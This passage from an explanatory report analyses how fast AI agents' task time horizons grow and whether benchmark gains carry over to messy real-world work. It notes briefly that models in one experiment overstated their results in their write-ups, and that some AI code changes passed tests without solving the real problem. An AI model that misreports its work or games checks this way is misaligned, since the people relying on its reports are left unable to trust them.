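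Later results fit a straight line poorly. A line through the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reaches about 11 hours in November 2026. By then, the best models had reached about a working week, although on a different set of tasks. This is good evidence that growth had not yet become linear, but a few more doublings at a similar pace can't show whether growth will later accelerate.

### How much do forecasts depend on this?

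The forecasting model that accompanied *AI 2027* gave equal weight to exponential and superexponential growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal criticised this choice in detail. One problem is that the time until the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the horizon's present length. It is always ten times as long as the next doubling takes, whether agents can now do one-hour tasks or one-second tasks.

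The model's team published a response, and a later version of the model included the option of exponential growth up to a certain horizon and superexponential growth after it. This makes the present horizon matter again, because agents with shorter horizons have further to go before growth speeds up. But someone has to choose where the change happens, and a team member called the option "fairly ad hoc".

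The AI Futures Model, which the same organisation released in December 2025, has a parameter d that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Difficulty is measured in effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Growth is exponential at d = 1 and superexponential below 1. With the default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a faster set of assumptions, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

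A simpler calculation in calendar time shows why the parameter matters so much. Suppose the horizon is now a 40-hour working week and the next doubling takes 3.6 months:

| Each later doubling takes | Time to a working year | Time to 100 working years | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% less time | 14 months | 21 months | 24 months |
| 8% less time | 17 months | 29 months | 45 months |
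| The same time | 20 months | 44 months | never |
| 8% more time | 24 months | 71 months | never |

Assuming superexponential rather than exponential growth changes the forecast date for AI completing year-long tasks, measured in human working time, by less than a year. The assumption makes a much larger difference to forecasts that require a horizon of decades or more. For dangerous tasks that would take one skilled person months, the current doubling time therefore matters more than whether growth is superexponential.

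The AI Futures Model forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. METR notes that d alone can move this date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for estimating d. The horizon an Automated Coder would need is also a guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

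That April update moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Besides the shorter requirement, an important reason was faster measured growth. They had put the present doubling time at 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5 months.

By August, the forecasters were less willing to rely on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be. They therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers work with AI.

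Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and leads to May 2028. The full model gave similar dates with all three methods. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but each method relies on estimates based on the forecasters' own judgement. Their overall medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

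### A slowdown in computing power

Horizon growth can also speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to how hard the next doubling is. In a 2025 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker treated the straight line on a logarithmic chart as a useful default. He said slower growth in inputs could flatten the line, while it could steepen after a major advance in model design or in a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more computing power.

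Becker, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin examined the slower case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Since compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the doubling time of horizons doubles. Going from a working week to a working year would then take 41 months, instead of 20 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

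Under a model that uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute, a one-month horizon at 80% success could arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay doesn't require a floor on the error rate or any increase in the difficulty of long tasks. But the model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, so the result holds only if AI doesn't greatly accelerate research on algorithms.

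### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence against that assumption comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

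The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

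Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute hadn't accelerated enough to explain a doubling, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't get more computing power, researchers' output must rise by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up close to this, at twelvefold, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

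Horizons would grow superexponentially if better models kept making research faster, so that each doubling helped bring the next one sooner. A one-time speedup, such as from doubling every seven months to doubling every three and a half, would only make the exponential steeper. Cotra thinks compounding acceleration is a reasonable default expectation. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Cotra points out that AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain a faster pace as ideas become harder to find.

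Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's assessment that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

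The new forecast doesn't depend on superexponential growth. One of its simpler methods extends the recent pace with no further acceleration and still gives a date before the end of 2027. Another extrapolates from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028.

AI-assisted research could make error rates halve faster in calendar time even if each halving required as much effective compute as the last. To test whether long tasks are themselves becoming easier, researchers would need to plot horizons against effective compute instead of dates. Growth that looks superexponential by date might then turn out to be exponential. The companies that train the models hold much of the data needed for this plot.

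## How long does a task take to go from rare to routine success?

A forecast of the 50% horizon predicts the date when agents will complete half the tasks of a given length. They complete a few of these tasks well before that date and still fail many well after it. To measure the time from rare to routine success, we call success rare when agents complete 10% of these tasks and routine when they complete 90%.

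The calculation assumes that the horizon doubles at a steady pace and that the success curve keeps its shape as it moves towards longer tasks. The time from rare to routine is then the number of doublings of task length between the 10% and 90% points on the curve, multiplied by the doubling time.

### Counting the doublings

With a constant hazard rate, a model succeeds 10% of the time on tasks 3.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, and 90% of the time on tasks 0.152 times as long. For success on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%, the horizon must therefore grow about 22-fold, or about 4.5 doublings. The simple compounding formula gives the same result.

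On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, success depends on the ratio of task length to horizon, raised to the power 0.6. This quantity must fall 22-fold, so the horizon must grow by a factor of 22^(1/0.6), or about 170, which is 7.4 doublings.

On METR's logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% success means raising the odds 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. According to *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had even odds at 137 minutes on METR's original tasks and 4:1 odds, or 80% success, at 25 minutes. The first length is 5.5 times the second, so a fourfold change in the odds corresponds to 2.45 doublings. Since 81 is 4 to the power 3.17, the full change takes 3.17 × 2.45, or about 7.8 doublings.

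The table converts these into months, using METR's original doubling time of seven months and the 3.6 months reported in November 2026:

| Success curve | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Months at 7 per doubling | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.5 | 31 | 16 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 7.4 | 52 | 27 |
| Logistic, from GPT-5 | 7.8 | 54 | 28 |

The last two rows are more realistic, because the hazard rate in METR's data is not constant. In those rows, the change from rare to routine success takes a little over two years at the recent pace. The calculation doesn't depend on task length, so ten-minute and ten-day tasks take equally long to become routine, although the change starts much later for ten-day tasks.

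The doubling time is the more reliable of the two inputs. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's reanalyses, and a change that size would shift the last figure in the table by less than three months. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that would shift the start and end dates equally, so the time between them would stay the same.

The width of the curve is harder to estimate. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 1 to 4.5 hours, and for its 80% horizon from 8 to 65 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a width of 6.3 to 8.2 doublings. The true width may be towards the lower end of that range, because until March 2026 METR's software made every model's curve too flat.

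The 10% and 90% points are also extrapolations. METR explains that its logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. If a model gets better at tasks it rarely completes, the fitted curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

### Does the curve keep its shape?

The main evidence that the success curve has a fixed shape is that the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats this as a puzzle, since one might expect 80% reliability to be much harder to achieve and the 80% horizon to grow more slowly as a result. A fixed shape would explain the matching rates, but it only describes the data and gives no reason to expect the pattern to last.

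*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the slope of the logistic curve may be changing from one model to the next, but describes the trend as noisy. If the curve became twice as steep between the time a task reached 10% success and the time it reached 90%, the rise would take 5.8 doublings instead of 7.8. If the curve became half as steep, the rise would take 11.7.

### One-hour tasks since 2023

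METR's published horizons make it possible to follow tasks of one length across successive models. The last column below applies the shape of GPT-5's curve to each model's 50% horizon on the January 2026 task set:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Estimated success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 50% |
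| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 64% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 88% |

Success on one-hour tasks therefore took just under three years to go from rare to almost routine. The horizon doubled 7.7 times in that period, or once every four and a half months on average. This checks the calculation only in part, because the horizons come from METR's tests but the percentages come from an assumed curve, whose shape the table doesn't test.

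The end of the rise is the least certain part. Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a success rate between 80% and 97% on one-hour tasks. Opus 4.6's fitted curve was flatter than GPT-5's, with success falling to 80% on tasks a little over one hour long. By that estimate, one-hour tasks were still not routine after three years. But a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and when METR counted those tasks as successes, the implied success rate on one-hour tasks was close to 90%.

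The estimated success rate rose by only three percentage points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 38 points in the next nine months, as the horizon grew twelvefold. The next twelvefold increase took a year. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. This may explain the fast growth after GPT-4o, since a small gain in ability could extend a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

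Counts of actual successes would be a better test, but METR had few long tasks when these models came out. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of those that take one to two hours and none of the longer ones. The longer group had only six tasks, and if they were independent, a model with a true success rate of almost 40% would have about a 5% chance of failing all six.

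Six months later, GPT-5 completed about half of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. This is weak evidence of a sudden leap from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's zero, because the two ranges of task length only partly overlap and a couple of tasks could account for much of the difference. Most of the longer tasks, which Claude failed, were also cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on them because the skill is dangerous. If so, Claude's zero is a poor guide to how well it could do other two-hour work.

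The results for short tasks are more solid. In March 2023, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning it completed about half of the tasks of that length. Two years later, METR reported that the best models completed almost all tasks shorter than four minutes. The rise from about half to almost all therefore took up to two years, compared with the 27 months predicted from a seven-month doubling time.

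### Why a single task can change faster

These figures are averages over many tasks of the same length. The success rate on an individual task can rise faster than the average, because tasks don't all start improving at the same time. If every task went from always failing to always succeeding overnight, but each on a different date, the average would still rise gradually.

GPT-5's repeated runs allow a rough estimate of how long a task takes to go from rare to routine success. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. With about six runs per task, mixed results correspond roughly to a success rate between 10% and 90%, so these tasks were partway from rare to routine success.

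The slope of the average curve gives the rate at which tasks enter and leave the group between rare and routine success. At its midpoint, GPT-5's curve rises by about 14 percentage points per doubling of the horizon, so about 14 tasks in every 100 enter the group during each doubling. Dividing the group's size, 33 tasks in every 100, by that rate gives the time each task spends in it, about 2.4 doublings. That is 17 months at the old pace and between eight and nine at the new one, less than a third of the time the average success rate takes to make the same change.

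This estimate comes from one model and one range of task lengths, and it assumes that tasks begin moving from rare to routine success at a steady rate. Still, 2.4 doublings is well below the 4.5 that a constant hazard would require even for a single task. The gap suggests that many tasks don't become possible through a steady decline in small, independent errors. An agent may acquire one missing skill, or become able to repair the mistake that used to end its runs.

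### Repeatable success in a training experiment

Dang, Just and Jia (2026) recorded changes of this kind task by task in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They made four versions from the same set of about 59,000 examples, changing only whether roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each example were used in training. Each version then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench eight times.

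| | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times out of eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved all eight times | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

On the 34 tasks that at least one of the four versions solved, the average success rate rose from 29% at 4,000 tokens to 41% at 12,000. It rose much more on some individual tasks. Success on a task involving incompatible Python software went from two attempts out of eight to all eight, and success on one involving the version-control program Git went from two to seven. On two other tasks, successes rose from two to five and from one to four. The models trained on 4,000 and 8,000 tokens never cracked the password of an encrypted archive, but the next two versions did so four and five times out of eight.

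Dang and colleagues warn that a difference of one or two successes could be chance, and they picked these examples because the changes were large. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the largest change. If ten successes fell at random among 16 attempts, the last eight attempts would all succeed only about once in 290 times. But with 34 tasks to choose from, the chance of at least one such result is about one in nine.

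Some of the improvement came from better recovery. In one task, the agent has to modernise the build process for a Fortran program. The build always fails at first, so every success requires a repair. The model trained on the first 4,000 tokens of each example succeeded twice, and the one trained on the first 16,000 succeeded seven times. The later parts of the examples show the stronger model dealing with failed commands, which would rarely appear in the openings alone.

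More training material also made the agent less reliable on some tasks. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 11 of the 34 tasks improved and 13 got worse, so the total number of successes barely changed. Successes on the Git task fell from seven to three. In some failed runs on another task, the agent wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the program while trying to fix the formatting.

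Training on selected examples made a model more reliable without increasing the number of tasks it could solve. Dang and colleagues first trained the model on 8,000 tokens, then continued to 16,000 using only the 75% of longer examples that the model found most predictable. This version and the ordinary 16,000-token version each solved 26 tasks at least once, but this version solved 14 of them at least six times out of eight, compared with 9 for the ordinary version.

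The experiment shows that a change in training can turn occasional success on particular tasks into dependable success while the average across tasks changes only modestly. However, it used a small model, and it tracked progress by the amount of training material, so it doesn't show how many months such changes take.

### Higher reliability, retries and accelerating growth

For some work, 90% is too low. METR notes that tasks where errors are costly and hard to detect may need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Raising the target to 99% adds about a year at the recent pace if the hazard is constant, and considerably longer on the other two curves. The table also shows the effect of superexponential growth in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time:

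| Success curve | Months from 10% to 90% | Months from 10% to 99% | 10% to 90%, superexponential | 10% to 99%, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 16 | 28 | 13 | 20 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 27 | 47 | 20 | 27 |
| Logistic, from GPT-5 | 28 | 43 | 20 | 26 |

If the doubling time stays at seven months, reaching 99% would take 55, 91 and 84 months respectively. The 99% figures are the least certain in the table because they depend heavily on the choice of curve.

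Being able to retry has the opposite effect. Suppose a user can make eight independent attempts at a task, can recognise a correct result, and loses nothing when an attempt fails. The chance of at least one success reaches 10% when a single attempt succeeds 1.3% of the time, and 90% when a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time. With a constant hazard, the change from rare to routine takes 1.6 doublings (about six months at the recent pace) instead of 4.5. Success also becomes routine for this user 3.7 doublings, or 13 months, earlier than for someone who gets one attempt.

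Retries help less when averaged over many tasks, because they do nothing for tasks the agent always fails. Dang and colleagues' 12,000-token model succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 29 tasks, which is enough for a user who can check the results, but it succeeded all eight times on only six.

Under superexponential growth, longer tasks would also become routine faster than shorter ones, rather than taking the same time. On the logistic curve, tasks that AI now completes 10% of the time would take 20 months to reach 90%. Tasks 32 times as long would reach 10% five doublings later, when each doubling took only 59% as long, so they would go from 10% to 90% in 12 months.

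## Do benchmark horizons carry over to messy real-world work?

AI agents went from rarely completing METR's one-hour tasks to completing them almost routinely in about three years. These tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. Much real work has neither. For example, an employee who is asked to find out why customers are leaving has to decide what to investigate, get information from colleagues, and judge when the answer is good enough. METR calls features like these "messiness".

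Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors. A task is messier if, for example, mistakes are irreversible, each attempt uses up a limited resource, the situation changes while the agent works, or success is hard to measure. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of levelling off on the messier tasks.

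This suggests that METR's trend may hold for messier work too, but the study covers only a narrow range of messiness. Every task was scored automatically, so even the messiest included no work that only a person can judge. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring and often involve dealing with others. They say such differences cast doubt on whether the rapid progress will generalise.

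### Why messy work makes errors harder to repair

Messiness can shorten an agent's horizon without making any step less reliable. If errors become harder to notice and the agent repairs only half of them in time instead of 90%, its horizon falls to a fifth of its length. Rahman and colleagues found that agents rarely catch mistakes that aren't exposed by something in the environment, such as a failing test.

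Irreversible actions limit how much error detection can help, even when it is perfect. A developer can restore an earlier version of a program, but can't unsend an email or recover money spent on a failed experiment. If a fifth of an agent's errors can't be undone, repairing all the others makes its horizon at most five times as long as with no repair.

Slow feedback makes an agent redo more work because it builds on its mistakes before finding out about them. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, learns only at the end of each block of steps whether the block contains an error, and must repeat the whole block if it does. It needs an average of 1.1 attempts per block if a block has 10 steps, 2.7 if it has 100, and about 150 if it has 500.

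Agents have become much better at responding to clear feedback. Kwa and colleagues found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of the 31 failed runs they read, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. The researchers noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends that evaluations distinguish the feedback a model received in training from the information it has while working. A model trained on millions of automatically graded exercises may have no grader when it does a real job.

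### Code that passes the tests

Researchers can directly compare automatic scores with human judgment on software tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, an agent changes a project's code and automatic tests check whether the change works. But the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. Judging the whole result this way is called holistic scoring.

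For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect differences in taste.

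METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models' approval rates from maintainers were 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some passed the tests without solving the original problem. Newer Claude models more often failed only on code quality, while GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

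The agents might have been able to write acceptable code despite the rejections, because they had only one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments. A human developer would normally revise the work and resubmit it. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. Still, the result shows that a test score of 60% doesn't mean an unsupervised agent would solve 60% of real problems acceptably.

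This penalty doesn't translate into a fixed reduction in horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all passing changes at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

Hidden faults may also be more common in larger changes. METR had earlier reviewed work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 harder problems, for which the human-written solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. None of the four test-passing changes METR checked was good enough to accept. This is a very small sample. Even if half of such changes were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance of finding none among four.

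The maintainer study gives only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

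### Horizons outside METR's software tasks

METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were bad at interpreting screen images.

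If the horizons for software and screen-based work double at the same pace, a 40- to 100-fold gap between them equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Screen-based work would then be about three to four years behind software at a doubling time of seven months, or 19 to 24 months behind at the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 analysis of five offensive cybersecurity benchmarks. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, which was doubling roughly every five months. Kwa and colleagues put o3's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks at around 110 minutes, about 18 times as long. The growth rates were much closer than the horizons, although Peters gave each model only one attempt per task.

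Task length predicts AI success better for some kinds of work than for others. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If the time a person needs for a job has little to do with how hard it is for AI, a time horizon for those jobs means little.

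### Do agents speed up real developers?

In early 2025, METR tested how useful AI was to experienced open-source developers by timing them on their own work, with tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers were 19% slower with AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help.

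Both results can be true. The developers knew their projects well, so they could often work quickly without AI, and their code had to meet the projects' full standards. Code that passes the tests but needs rewriting may take more time to check and repair than it saves. METR says that the high rejection rate in its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

By February 2026, the trial's result was out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that newer models probably speed developers up materially. It adds that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest, because some developers stayed out of the study, or kept certain tasks out of it, rather than risk having to work without AI where they expected it to help a great deal.

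Measuring time per task was also a problem in the follow-up, because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer does three tasks in parallel and each takes 50% longer, every task looks slower even though the developer's output has doubled. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is looking for alternatives, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

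A 19% slowdown followed by a probable speed-up within about a year is evidence against a permanent barrier between benchmarks and real work. But both studies measured people working with AI. A developer who notices a bad design and redirects the agent is doing some of the error recovery that an agent working alone would have to do itself.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

More direct evidence about agents on real work comes from the companies that build them. When OpenAI's researchers delegate a task that would take a person two to four hours, its agents complete it 46% of the time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That puts their 50% horizon for this work at roughly two to four hours. On METR's November tasks, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about a working week, which is 10 to 20 times as long.

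In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) sees this kind of gap as a serious problem for forecasts based on benchmarks. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

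The 80% comparison may exaggerate the difference in ability because some real requests are impossible to complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks were impossible and an agent had GPT-5's success curve on the rest, the impossible tasks would shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of five and a half, but its 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

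Differences in how the studies measure human time could explain much of the remaining gap. METR times outsiders, while OpenAI gives task lengths in researchers' time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to do tasks on METR's own code, and that agents' results fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher two to four hours could take an outsider 10 to 72 hours, a range that includes METR's working week. The researcher still gets less help than the benchmark suggests, but much of the shortfall may be due to the agent's lack of context.

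The widening gap is harder to interpret, because four months covers little more than one doubling at the recent pace. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and if they give better agents harder jobs of the same length, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

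### Tasks that require judgment

Even experts in a field find it difficult to judge whether research is worth doing, and no test can settle it quickly. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require this kind of judgment in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

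The accounts of the first task seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also quotes METR's description of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if the bar was lower than usefulness, for example if a design could pass for competent work without being one METR would want to use.

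On either reading, the designs improved within a year. A count of useful designs would miss this improvement while the count was still zero, just as exact-match scoring hid the gradual progress at issue in the dispute over emergent abilities. The ratings don't give a growth rate comparable to the doubling time for software tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

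METR's tests of individual models show a similar difference between clean and open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent that makes such mistakes can carry out every later step correctly and still produce a useless result, without triggering an error message.

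By September, METR (2026) had judged an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

Inventing a new method may be harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to come up with a training method as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so someone relying on them would have had to find a hidden error before the next stage of research.

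One likely reason for the lag is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. More training of the same kind could therefore lengthen horizons on clean tasks without much improving judgment.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents have nevertheless completed some very large real projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, took 11 days to translate about 535,000 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust.

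GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a November 2026 article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

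These projects must have depended on finding and fixing errors rather than getting every line right the first time. Even at one error per 10,000 lines, the first draft of a Bun translation would contain more than 50 errors on average.

A rewrite makes this unusually easy. The old program defines what the new one should do, so an agent can give both the same input and compare the results. Developers can often reuse existing tests. Agents can also translate many pieces of the program separately. A mistake does little harm if someone finds it before users switch to the new version. The engineers had already decided that the program should exist and roughly what it should do, which required the most judgment, before the agents started.

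Besides the C compiler, Cotra mentions a web browser and a new version of a very large game. These projects were also very well specified, and the results were imperfect but better than most people had expected.

The rewrites show that an agent's effective horizon depends partly on how much work people put into making the task checkable. A company can turn some messy work into clean work by writing detailed specifications, building tests and assigning an engineer to settle unclear questions. For a rewrite, most of that preparation already exists. For a new product, working out what to specify may be most of the job. As the newsletter Understanding AI notes, goals may also change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

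### A fixed lag or a missing ability?

This evidence may mean that horizons are shorter on messy work than on clean work by a roughly constant factor. If horizons on messy tasks are a tenth as long but double at the same pace, they reach any given length about a year later at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about two years later at seven months. METR's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks supports this interpretation, as do the similar growth rates in different fields.

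The other interpretation is that messy work requires abilities that clean tasks don't measure, such as choosing a worthwhile goal or noticing a fault that no test reveals. Progress on benchmarks would then be weak evidence of progress in these abilities. The judgment tasks and the maintainers' rejections support this interpretation, though neither shows that the unmeasured abilities are improving more slowly.

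Similar trends so far don't rule out the second interpretation. Suppose an agent can fail a task through errors that tests detect or through hidden ones, each with a constant hazard rate. A clean benchmark counts only the detectable errors. If developers keep reducing those but the hidden errors alone would limit the agent to a 50% horizon of 10 hours, this is what happens:

| Horizon on the clean benchmark | Horizon when hidden errors also count |
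|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 minutes |
| 4 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 16 hours | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| 64 hours | 8 hours 40 minutes |

When the clean horizon grows from one hour to four, the messy horizon grows about threefold, so a small study might find no difference between the trends. But the messy horizon grows by only about 40% when the clean one grows from 16 hours to 64. Kwa and colleagues compared the two trends when the best model's horizon was under two hours, so their result is weak evidence about tasks that take days or weeks.

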